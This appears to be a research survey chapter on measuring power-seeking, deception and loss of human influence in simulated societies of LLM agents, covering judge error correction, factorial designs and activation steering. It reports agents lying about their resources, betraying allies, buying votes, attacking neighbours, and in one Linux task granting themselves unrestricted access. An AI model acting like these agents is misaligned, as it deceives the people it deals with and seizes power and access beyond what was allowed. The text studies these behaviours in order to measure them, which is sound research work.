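Every agent should run on the same base model during the test, or the result will reflect the model's skill as well as the power of the agent's position. Refusals should be counted separately, because a model that refuses to expel a neighbour scores the same as one that tries and fails, but only the failed attempt is evidence that the position is weak. Where refusals are common, a simple program that uses the agent's rights to pursue the goal can show what the position allows.

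## Counting attempts to gain power

To find out whether agents try to gain power, researchers decide which acts qualify as attempts and count them in the simulation's log. A judge, usually another language model, labels the acts. In the more careful studies, researchers then check the labels against the simulation's records of payments, votes and attacks.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) was an early case. According to *PAVE* (2026), it placed agents in 134 text adventures, where they deceived, harmed and sought power whenever this raised their reward. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that each scene has values for physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being and social influence. The power score is the total of these values over a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs. Because the scenes are written in advance, researchers can label them once and score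 any agent that plays. A simulated town produces new text in every run, so someone has to label each run afterwards.

### Counting what legislators say

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The agents debated and passed laws over ten sessions. A budget crisis hit in the fourth session and a water shortage in the ninth.

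The study measures power-seeking with the Power-Preservation Index. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as proposals to ban the minority party from a debate or to bypass the legislature in an emergency. It rates each match as low, medium or high severity and combines the ratings into a weighted score. The score has no natural unit, so it is useful only for comparing societies.

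| Institutions | Power-Preservation Index | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter of principles, mediated debate | 0.45 | 9 |

All three societies used first-past-the-post elections. The charter of principles, included in the prompts of the legislative and executive agents, instructed them to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. Adding the charter halved the index, and adding a mediator halved it again. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, although Srinivasan and Patapati did only a few runs for each set of institutions.

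It's less clear that the institutions restrained anything beyond speech. An agent whose prompt protects minority participation will probably stop proposing to ban the minority, but it may pursue the same aim in politer words. A program that matches language could flag a legislator who quotes an emergency decree in order to oppose it, and miss a blandly worded amendment that extends the prime minister's term. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that the index can miss subtle manipulation. Counting the enacted laws that moved power from one office to another would be a useful second measure.

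### Values and power-seeking in CIVA

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge. Their simulated community, CIVA, has 25 agents running on GPT-4o and three factories, whose workers share the output equally. Agents start with 7 to 9 units of resources and need about one a day to survive. They can make gifts, spend resources to add a new resident, merge factories or attack one another. A successful attack eliminates the victim and gives its resources to the attacker. Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker is richer relative to the victim.

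The researchers added a few sentences to the agents' prompts that embraced or rejected one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They then tracked the population, averaged over the run and compared with its starting size. Five values proved critical:

- **Benevolence and security.** The population quickly collapsed when all agents rejected either one.
- **Power and stimulation.** The population stayed low when all agents embraced either one.
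- **Tradition.** The population did better when agents rejected it, partly because they accepted newcomers more readily.

Conformity, by contrast, made almost no difference. Agents that rejected power insisted so strongly on equality that they had little incentive to expand, and the community became more fragile.

The population measure also depended on the mix of values. In a version with 15 agents, it approached zero once about half of them embraced power. It was nearly twice as high when all agents embraced benevolence as when 75% did. Each setting had only three runs, so these thresholds are rough.

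GPT-5 then read the logs in three-day windows and counted seven behaviours, including deception and power-seeking. It counted a message as deception if it contradicted what the agent believed or intended, as recorded in the agent's daily private note. In one case, an agent privately noted that resident 0 was vulnerable, invited resident 0 to join an attack on resident 13, and then attacked resident 0. Embracing power correlated at 0.87 with both deception and betrayal.

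Power-seeking is harder to identify. The judge's instructions define it as action aimed mainly at control, influence or resources beyond what short-term survival requires. Action to avoid an imminent loss counts as self-preservation. But the paper's example of self-preservation is an agent that attacked "to survive and increase my strength", while its example of power-seeking is an agent that hoped to "bolster my influence and ensure survival". The second agent also wrote about gaining respect, but both agents had both motives. A firmer rule would be to use the records to count an attack as power-seeking only if the attacker already owned, say, five days' supplies.

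Zhang and colleagues checked 30 labelled windows by hand and found no errors. That is encouraging, but a judge that mislabelled nearly 10% of windows would still pass such a check about one time in 20. The windows are also too short for the judge to connect a promise on day 2 with an attack on day 20.

### Checking flags against the records

The most thorough audit comes from Emergence World, the platform with five towns. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 actions, 50 at a time. They then checked every action it flagged as deceptive against the credit ledger, the vote and proposal tables, and the action log.

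| Town | Deception flags | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False positives | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 flags were confirmed. Most of the confirmed lies across the towns were false claims of poverty. For example, one agent in the Grok town begged for a credit, saying it was dying, when it had about 15.

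The false positives included accurate accusations. When an agent complained that another had stolen 5 credits and committed arson, the judge labelled the complaint as fabricated, although the records confirmed both crimes. The judge received only one batch of actions at a time, so it often could not check whether an accusation was true. It also classified open offers to buy votes as deception, even though the offers contained no lie.

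The Claude agents announced experiments in which they then spread claims they knew to be false, in order to measure how the town would react. Akkil and colleagues list the 11 flags from these experiments separately so that readers can decide whether to count them.

The Claude town had the most confirmed deception despite its lack of crime, but its agents did not necessarily lie more often than the others. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, which gives about one confirmed lie per eight agent-days. The Grok town died out within four days, so its rate was at least one per ten agent-days. The counts also depend on audience size, because a lie told to five agents produces five flags. The Claude town's 29 flags came from about six episodes.

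### Attempts and successes

The same audit counted a lie as confirmed if the records contradicted it, whether or not anyone believed it, but counted a vote purchase only if it was completed. The 18 confirmed lies in the Claude town are therefore a count of attempts, while the two confirmed vote purchases across all five towns are a count of successes. The lies are better compared with the roughly 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok town, which were also attempts.

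Writing down both standards before the first run avoids this confusion. The table's rows on votes and bribes follow Akkil and colleagues, and the other rows extend the idea.

| Act | Evidence of an attempt | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a vote | A message offers something for a vote | The payment and the promised vote both appear in the records |
| Bribing an agent to harm a third | A message offers payment for the harm | The payment arrives and the harm follows |
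| Begging under false pretences | The claimed balance contradicts the ledger | Another agent sends credits in response |
| Removing a rival | An agent proposes an expulsion | The vote passes and the rival is gone |

Even a completed vote purchase may have changed nothing. In the Claude town, almost every vote was a yes, so an agent that paid for a yes vote would probably have received it without paying.

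Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found a similar gap between offers and completed deals. Five agents play 20 rounds, deciding in each how much to pay into a shared fund. Every five rounds they elect a manager, who can reward or punish them. Candidates can send private messages, and the researchers searched these for offers of favours in return for votes.

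When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus made such offers, at 20.0 and 12.0 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). When it paid 5 tokens a round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26.0, and three other models also made offers. GPT-4o made none in either case. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from promise to vote and reward.

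In groups running on a single model, the first elected manager won every later election. Counting only changes of manager would have shown no contest for power. The offers may still have helped managers stay in office. Each setting had only five runs, and nobody has checked the message labels against human judgement, so small differences between models mean little.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

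When power-seeking is rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are real attempts to gain power. The judge catches 90% of them, which is 18, but also flags 2% of the other 980 messages, or about 20. More than half of its 38 flags are then wrong, and the measured rate of attempts is 3.8% when the true rate is 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for both kinds of error and reporting a confidence interval. The correction is:

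true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02, which is the true rate. The two error rates have to come from messages that people have labelled, including some that the judge did not flag. The audit in Emergence World includes no unflagged messages. Its judge caught every punch, theft and arson, which leave an obvious record, but nobody knows how many lies it missed.

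*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) did check text that its judge had not flagged. The study simulated governments whose agents played institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. The judge searched 28,112 transcript segments for 14 kinds of corruption. At least three people then labelled each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing the judge's verdicts. Measured against their majority vote, 82% of the judge's flags were correct, and it found 74% of the corrupt segments. The annotators agreed with one another only 82% of the time, so the human labels were also imperfect.

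The study counts a run as a failure if at least one segment meets its thresholds for severity and confidence. This keeps one long episode from counting many times, but every extra segment gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. With roughly 150 segments per run, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments would find a failure in 78% of clean runs. The thresholds should remove many such errors, but the results for models that failed in every run are still hard to interpret.

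A judge may also be more accurate on one model's writing than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a single correction for all models can reverse a comparison between them. The mixed town shows how this could happen, since all four flags on its Claude agents were false positives and all three on its Grok agents were correct. Applying the town's average accuracy to both would have made the Claude agents look less honest, and the Grok agents more honest, than the records showed.

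### Agents told to want power

Many agents in these studies had instructions that encouraged ambition. Some personas in *Democracy-in-Silico* have hidden agendas or believe that "power is the only currency that matters". In CIVA, the prompt for embracing power instructs agents to pursue authority and dominance, and a general instruction forbids them to act out of character. An agent that attacks its neighbours under this prompt is therefore partly following instructions, although Zhang and colleagues describe the behaviour as autonomous because they added no persona beyond the value.

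Under a literal definition, behaviour aimed at gaining power is power-seeking no matter who suggested the aim, and there are good reasons to count it. People will give real agents competitive roles, and an instruction to be ambitious usually leaves the means open. A politician can win by persuasion, but one legislator in *Democracy-in-Silico* threatened to cut projects in its colleagues' districts unless they passed a bill. Researchers can also fairly compare how well different institutions restrain the same ambitious agents.

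However, such a count is poor evidence that the base model would seek power unprompted. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested single agents that maintained a Linux computer, and counted only actions beyond what the task required. For example, if the task was to create a user account with limited rights, an agent that also gave itself unrestricted access was seeking power. After correction for the judges' errors, the rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5% for each of seven models. When the prompt explicitly called for power-seeking, the judges detected it every time. These prompted runs are a valuable test of the judges, but they provide little evidence of what the models do by default.

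It helps to record whether the prompt required each act, encouraged it or did neither. In Emergence World, the resource strategist is prompted to lobby agents before votes, and every agent has an "influence" score that falls unless the agent does things like getting proposals accepted, so lobbying there is at least partly obedience. No prompt suggested lying about credits, so the agents' false claims of poverty are better evidence about the models themselves, although the agents knew they would die without energy.

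## Separating the effects of persona, scaffold and model

When one agent in a simulated town ends up with most of the credits, the cause may be the scaffold, an instruction in the persona prompt, or a tendency in the base model that appears whatever its instructions. The right response depends on the cause. A researcher can change the scaffold's turn order or delete a sentence from the prompt, but a tendency in the model may well reappear in other software that uses the same model.

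Many simulations can't separate the effects of persona, scaffold and model. The agents that attacked their neighbours in CIVA were often prompted to pursue dominance. In Emergence World, Grok agents held ten roles in their own town but only three of those roles in the mixed town. Differences between agents can't explain the intellectual elites that formed among identical agents, but either the scaffold or the shared model could.

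### Running every combination

A factorial design runs every combination of the settings under study. Two personas, two scaffolds and two models make eight combinations, or cells. Running every cell from the same nine starting states, the minimum number of pairs suggested earlier, takes 72 runs.

A neutral persona gives the agent a name, a job and some history, but no aims that concern wealth, rank or rivals. Such personas are hard to write because their wording can prompt the behaviour being measured. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychology experiments with language-model agents, warns that its descriptions of agreeable and disagreeable agents share words with several of the outcomes it measures. An agent described as generous will probably give gifts, which tells us little about the model. The study also ran agents with no persona, which is a useful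 third setting because even a neutral biography can change behaviour.

Swapping the scaffold means changing whatever could plausibly favour one agent, such as the turn order, the memory or the ranking of messages. Small details can have large effects on behaviour. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open-weight models through cooperation, bargaining and naming games, changing one detail at a time. Changing the content of the prompt, for example by adding a self-interested persona, shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information in a different form did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those shifts were large. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. An instruction to reason step by step,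 which many researchers would consider harmless, lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 99 points.

For the model, one of the settings can be the random program suggested earlier as a baseline.

When a mixed society has only a few roles, a researcher can test every assignment of models to roles rather than only rotating them. *EO-Agents* (2026) did this for a chain of three agents that filter, write and judge research hypotheses, using all eight combinations of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a single assignment, a researcher couldn't tell whether a high score came from a good writer or a lenient judge.

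### When the effect depends on the combination

Suppose a town runs on either Model A or Model B. Its agents have either a neutral persona or an ambitious one, which is the neutral persona plus a statement that they want to control the town. The invented numbers below are the average final Gini coefficients.

| | Neutral persona | Ambitious persona |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.62 |

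Replacing Model A with Model B doesn't change the Gini coefficient with the neutral persona, but raises it by 0.20 with the ambitious persona. The average effect of the model is 0.10, which is wrong for both personas. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.20 − 0 = 0.20.

In this town, wealth becomes much more concentrated only when Model B has an ambitious persona. A researcher who tested only neutral personas would conclude that the models were equally safe, and one who tested only ambitious personas might conclude that Model B was power-hungry by nature. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline would also miss the combined effect. Starting from Model A with a neutral persona, making the persona ambitious raises wealth concentration by 0.02 and switching to Model B doesn't change it, so we would expect 0.42 with both changes, but the actual figure is 0.62.

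Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many runs. If the Gini varies between runs in the same cell with a standard deviation of 0.06, then with nine independent runs per cell, the average model effect has a standard error of 0.06/√9, or 0.02. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice as large, at 0.04. An interaction of 0.20 would be obvious, but one of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed.

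A society adds another complication, because agents may act on a prompt directly or follow neighbours who acted on it. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) has a good design for separating the two. Some clones of one model receive a brief and interact for 30 rounds, some receive a brief and never interact, some interact without a brief, and some do neither. Another group receives the same briefs and makes the same number of model calls, but generates text in private instead of talking to partners. Without this group, an apparent effect of conversation could come from generating more text.

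### A town economy, one change at a time

Regmi and colleagues tested the world, the memory and the model separately in their town economy, a simulation of the Lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. Its 100 agents work and shop, and some own one of the 762 businesses. The study covers 91 runs. For each comparison, the researchers ran the same random seeds with and without one change.

The first change, meant as a placebo, used a second, independently generated assignment of agents to places. The second removed the tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories. The third was the switch from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b mentioned earlier. An asterisk marks differences with p < 0.05, uncorrected for the number of outcomes tested.

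| Change | Pairs of runs | Final Gini | Median wealth | Agents changing fifth | Failure rate of economic actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | 6 | +0.1% | −0.2% | −7.5% | −15.5%* |
| No memory | 6 | +0.4% | −4.1% | −9.0% | −4.4% |
| New model | 9 | +5.8%* | −22.9%* | +62.4%* | +110.4%* |

The model mattered most. Its effects had the lowest p-value possible with nine pairs, so each outcome moved in the same direction in all nine. But the Gini coefficient rose only from about 0.67 to 0.71.

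The layout was a less perfect placebo than the paper suggests. It did not affect the Gini coefficient, but agents made 9% more tool calls and their economic actions failed less often, in all six pairs. With eight outcomes tested, these differences may be due to chance. They may also mean that behaviour can change without affecting the distribution of wealth within two weeks.

That possibility also weakens the finding about memory. The researchers acknowledge that six pairs are few, and the agents' final wealth ranking was almost the same as their starting one, so memory had little movement to affect. In the single 26-week run, the Gini fell from 0.674 to about 0.64 by week 10, almost as large a change as the new model caused in two weeks, but in the opposite direction. Nobody has removed the agents' memory for ten weeks, so its effect over that period is unknown.

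The town also gave agents few chances to use memory in their dealings with each other. Between 94% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited simultaneous conversations, and all 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation failed, though agents kept trying. Memory might matter much more in a town where agents can negotiate, remember promises and punish those who break them. A study that changes one factor at a time can't detect such an interaction between two parts of the scaffold.

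It's also unclear how much of the model's effect comes from its economic choices. To get gpt-oss-20b working, the researchers doubled its output limit, changed a compression setting and repaired garbled tool names. Even then, its economic actions failed about twice as often as Qwen's. An agent that can't reliably complete a purchase or start a shift may end up poorer whatever it chooses to do. Making the Qwen agents' actions fail at the same rate would show how much of the difference comes from failed actions. The researchers had planned to include a third model, but the server rejected its tool calls, so the comparison covers only two.

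### Money that stops moving

The same study tracked where money went, which helps explain why so little changed. One day into some runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen days later, they still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

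Businesses kept the extra money from the twelvefold rise in tourism described earlier. About 1.5 times as many of them traded and each earned about three times as much, but the share of revenue they paid in wages fell from 90% to 20%. Only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items ever changed price.

Owners therefore gained from the boom without any sign that they were trying to. The software allowed them to raise prices and wages, but agents used the price tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 tool calls per run. The researchers accept that the world's fixed menus are partly responsible. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but didn't test this. If the reminder worked, the cause would lie at least partly in the prompt. If it worked for only one of the two models, the result would be an interaction like the one in the invented town.

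Agents that hoard money seriously limit a study of power, because wealth gives an agent power over others mainly when the agent spends it, lends it or threatens to withhold it. A town of savers can therefore have a high Gini coefficient for wealth and very little domination.

### Models and personas on a social network

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Regmi and colleagues crossed personas with models in 214 simulations of a social network. The personas came from the profiles and posts of real agents on Moltbook. Each simulation divided 20, 30 or 40 agents equally among two, three or four open-weight models. The researchers kept the personas fixed and rotated the models across groups of personas, so the same character ran on different models in different runs.

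One study measured how many comments an agent received per post, and how much of the variation in that number the base model and the persona each explained.

| Models in the network | Explained by base model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Agents running on gpt-oss-20b received the most comments in 94% of the two-model and three-model runs that included it, averaging 1.42 times their fair share. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when run on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b.

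The growing share explained by the model is harder to interpret. It may have grown partly because all the four-model runs in the table included both the most popular model, gpt-oss-20b, and the least popular, Magistral-Small. Only 94 of the 190 smaller runs included gpt-oss-20b.

Writing style seems to explain much of the agents' popularity. A simple classifier could identify which of the five models wrote a text 92% of the time, even though the agents also expressed their personas. Style and post length best predicted comments, and adding the model's identity barely improved the prediction. Posts by gpt-oss-20b were longer than average, and adjusting for length roughly halved its advantage in the four-model runs. Researchers could test whether style is the cause by having one model rewrite another's posts without changing their claims, then checking whether the comments change with the style.

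None of this shows that gpt-oss-20b was influential, because the network had no votes or shared decisions that a popular agent could sway.

The scaffold could even reverse the models' popularity ranking. By default, the software temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting if they had written too large a share of the posts. Without this limit, agents running on GLM-4 wrote 74% to 83% of all posts. In the three-model network, removing the limit reduced comments on gpt-oss-20b's posts from 27% above the level expected by chance to 52% below it, and GLM-4 became the most popular model.

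How often Qwen agents commented on gpt-oss-20b's posts also depended on how random each agent's feed was. They did so 19% more often than chance would predict with the usual randomness, 35% more often with a nearly random feed, and no more often than chance when everyone saw the same ranking. The researchers conclude that gpt-oss-20b's posts are attractive in themselves and that the ranking doesn't create the effect. That seems right for the default network, but another model may get the attention on a platform that ranks posts differently. The test without the posting limit also used only one random seed, so the exact figures could easily change.

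### When the story matters more than the persona

A prompt also contains a story about the task, which can affect behaviour independently of the persona. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *The Story Shapes the Agent* with three investigation games. The agent traces a disease outbreak on an island, repairs a computer fault, or solves a diamond theft in a mansion. All three games have four stages and offer the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around.

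Agents played 1,890 sessions of the games, using ten personas and three models. A game's story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in how much agents read, talked and tested than the persona did. Agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the murder mystery. The researchers call these tendencies narrative priors and suggest that the models learned them from similar stories in their training data.

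The computer game has five characters to talk to and the disease game has seven. Characters make up 29% of the people and documents in the computer game and 37% in the disease game, but talking made up about 6% of actions in the computer game and 29% in the disease game. This difference in behaviour is much too large for the number of characters to explain easily.

Replacing the names of the actions with meaningless codes didn't remove the pattern either. In the disease game, the share of actions that were talking rose from 31% to 52%. Direct orders worked better than personas, but how much agents complied still depended on the story when Wang and colleagues told them to devote at least 60% of their actions to one kind.

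Personas had strong effects within a single game. With one model, the success rate in the disease game ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But these effects rarely carried over to other games. A classifier trained to recognise personas in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The personas that carried over best between games mentioned concrete behaviour. One described an agent that prefers to learn through "conversation" and "discussion". When the researchers rewrote it in abstract terms with much the same meaning, the correlation between its behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A persona meant to produce ambitious agents in several worlds should therefore mention specific acts, such as standing for office, if the aim is to compare how the worlds respond. The same wording would invalidate a test of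 whether an agent chooses those acts itself.

These were single agents solving puzzles, so we don't know how much a story changes the distribution of power in a group. The SovSim result for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed the same when the king was renamed Agent D, which suggests that some results don't depend on the labels. Still, a study that finds domination in a medieval kingdom should test the same rules in another setting, such as an office, before attributing the result to the model.

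### When identity matters more than payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), Manoranjan and Gaikwad found that a persona could dominate behaviour. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. The experiment independently varied whether agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw a full table of payoffs or only a story that implied them.

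In 12 of the 53 scenarios, everyone making the environmentally harmful choice was a Nash equilibrium. The table shows how often Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in these scenarios, with 60 runs per cell.

| | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|
| With personas | About 0% | About 0% |
| Without personas | About 0% | 90% |

These results are a real example of the pattern in the invented town. Showing the payoffs had almost no effect on agents with personas and a very large effect on agents without them. The effect also depended on the model. The smaller Qwen-7B reached 65% in the same cell, while Llama-8B and Mistral-7B stayed at 0% in all four cells. A study that tested only Llama would have found no effect of personas or payoffs in these scenarios.

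Qwen-32B does not consistently follow payoffs even without a persona. In the other 41 scenarios, where the payoffs supported the environmentally friendly outcome, the model without personas reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when the payoffs were hidden, but in only 16.6% when it could see them. One possible reason is that the version without personas told agents to act strategically, which may itself suggest selfish choices. That version was therefore not neutral, and a further condition without this instruction would help.

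### Why these results are compatible

The base model mattered more than the persona on the social network, the story mattered more than the persona in the investigation games, and the persona mattered more than the payoffs in the policy games. These findings don't conflict, because the share of variation that a factor explains depends on how different its settings are.

Suppose the story moves a score up or down by 6 points and the persona moves it up or down by 2. If all combinations are equally common and there is no interaction, the story contributes a variance of 36 and the persona a variance of 4, so the story explains nine times as much. If the model and the story stay the same but stronger personas move the score up or down by 12 points, the persona contributes a variance of 144, four times as much as the story.

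The personas in the investigation games were learning styles, such as careful or intuitive, which don't change an agent's goals. The personas in the policy games described what each party wanted, so they were directly relevant to its choice. The policy games compared personas with payoffs but always kept the environmental story. Llama and Mistral never reached the harmful equilibrium, even without personas, so the story alone may have biased them towards the green choice. Keeping the payoffs but replacing "pollute" and "clean" with neutral actions in another setting would test this.

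Whether the base model or the persona explains more also depends on the outcome measured. On the social network, the base model explained more when the researchers counted comments per post. In the two-model runs, the persona seemed to explain more when they counted all comments, because it affected how often an agent posted. A claim that the model matters more than the persona should therefore name the outcome and the range of personas.

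If there isn't enough money to vary everything, it is sensible to start by varying the model and the wording of the prompt. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether simulations reproduce known experimental effects and found that success depended on both of these, but not detectably on population size or background information.

### Changing a disposition without changing the prompt

An ambitious persona may make the agent more ambitious, but it also reveals to the agent what the researcher expects. Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's internal activity instead of the prompt.

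Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared steering with prompting on Llama-3.3-70B. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers recorded these numbers while the model made safe and risky choices, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell the two apart. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of these numbers. Steering adds a multiple of that direction:

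h′ = h + λŵ

Here ŵ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and λ is the strength. A positive λ makes risky choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

In the test, an agent chose between a certain 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. The two options are worth the same on average when the prize is 100 tokens. Without steering, agents switched to the gamble at about 125. A prompt describing the agent as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25, less than the 50 tokens it could have taken for certain. Adjusting the steering parameter λ could set the switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

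They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Amplifying two features related to risk moved the switching point to between 65 and 75, depending on the strength of the amplification. A sparse autoencoder is better for discovering what is active inside the model, while a probe is easier to calibrate for a trait chosen in advance.

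In a study of power, such fine control would let researchers raise a disposition gradually and find the level at which one agent starts to dominate. But steering doesn't always beat prompting. In a bargaining game, carefully chosen examples in the prompt also shifted behaviour gradually.

The label on a direction can also be wrong. In that bargaining game, the researchers treated accepting a low offer as altruism. But a purely selfish agent would also accept, because rejecting the offer leaves it with nothing. The probe may therefore have found a willingness to accept offers that has little to do with altruism. A direction for power-seeking needs testing in situations unlike those used to find it.

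Steering may not work equally well in both directions. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering towards altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, but steering away from it didn't reliably make the model more selfish. So if steering away from ambition had no effect, that would be only weak evidence that ambition played no part.

Strong steering can also damage the model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tried to steer five traits in an agent with tools, and concluded that the vectors acted along one general axis of agency. At the highest strengths, the agent stopped using its tools. A steered agent that no longer competes for office may therefore be unable to carry out the steps needed to run. Researchers should check that it can still do ordinary tasks, and include a control agent steered equally strongly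 in a random direction.

Successfully steering individual agents may still leave the group's behavior unchanged. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents held open-ended conversations that stayed within a narrow range of meanings. Steering the models to agree less readily didn't reliably widen that range, and neither did mixing models or replacing the scaffold. A model responding only to its own earlier output showed a similar pattern, so the pattern didn't require conversation between agents. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

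Fan, Murugan and colleagues steered only single agents, and their method requires access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models. In a town running on an open-weight model, a researcher could test each combination of three steering conditions (towards power-seeking, in a random direction and none) with neutral and ambitious personas. If steering towards power-seeking raises the concentration of power even with the neutral persona, then a power-seeking disposition can concentrate power without a persona that encourages it. The researcher would still need to check the runs with no steering and a neutral persona to find out whether the model already has that disposition.

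## Defining people's loss of influence

A loss of influence is a difference from some other situation, so a single measurement of people's influence can't show one. The researcher has to choose that other situation as a baseline. In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power over people as the ability to make them act in ways they would not otherwise have chosen. Oberman points out that the word "otherwise" already refers to a baseline.

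### Five people and five agents

Suppose five people make a decision by averaging their positions. If all five raise their positions by 10, the outcome rises by 10. If five agents who never change their positions then join the group, the same shift by the people raises the outcome by only 5. This loss of influence is called dilution, and it would be just as large if the five newcomers were people who never changed their positions.

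If the outcome rises by only 3, dilution accounts for 5 of the 7 points lost, and the other 2 need another explanation. The table shows three candidates that produce the same outcome.

| Explanation | People's final positions | Agents' final positions | Average of all ten | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution only | +10 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Agents persuade people to change less | +6 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
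| Agents move the other way | +10 | −4 | +3 | +3 |
| Whoever sets the agenda limits the change | +10 | 0 | +5 | +3 |

To tell these apart, a researcher has to record what people wanted before the discussion, what everyone finally proposed and what the group did. Even then, the people counted in the persuasion row may not have been swayed by arguments. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from several AI systems at once, discusses the possibility that people conform to a panel just because it is large or seems human.

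People can also lose influence without the agents gaining any. To tell whether the agents have gained influence, the researcher can raise their positions by 10 while holding the people's fixed. If the outcome rises by 7, the agents have more influence than their half of the seats explains, which is dominance. If it rises by only 3, the agents are no more influential than the people, and something else, such as a rule that favours the status quo, is limiting the change.

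Under some voting rules, newcomers can increase a person's influence. Suppose three people have 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs a majority. The person with three votes decides everything, so the other two have no voting power on the Banzhaf index. If an agent joins with one vote, a majority becomes four votes out of six, so the person with three votes needs at least one more. Each of the other two people now has 10% of the voting power, although their share of the votes has fallen from 20% to 17%. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) credits this "paradox of new members" to Brams and Affuso, who in 1976 gave real examples, including the US Electoral College.

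### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline determines how large the loss is. Here are some options for the group whose outcome rose by 3:

| Baseline | Rise in the outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The five people before the agents joined | 10 | 7 |
| Five more people, who keep their positions | 5 | 2 |
| Five more people, who also move by 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Five passive agents that keep their positions | 5 | 2 |
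| Five passive agents that abstain | 10 | 7 |

Comparing the group with its earlier self gives the total effect of adding the agents, including the effect of a larger group, but other things may change in the meantime. If a drought begins just after the agents join a simulated town, people might have lost influence anyway. Research on side effects, which tries to keep AI systems from disrupting their surroundings, has the same problem. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that a comparison with the starting state can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a run of the original group for the same length of time without agents avoids this problem.

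Replacing the agents with more people shows whether it matters that the newcomers are agents. For example, the traffic experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares 20-seat groups containing 5, 10 or 15 agents with a human benchmark under matching rules. The researcher still has to specify whose influence to measure. In the table, the loss is 2 for the original five people if the five newcomers do not move, but 7 for people in general if all ten move together.

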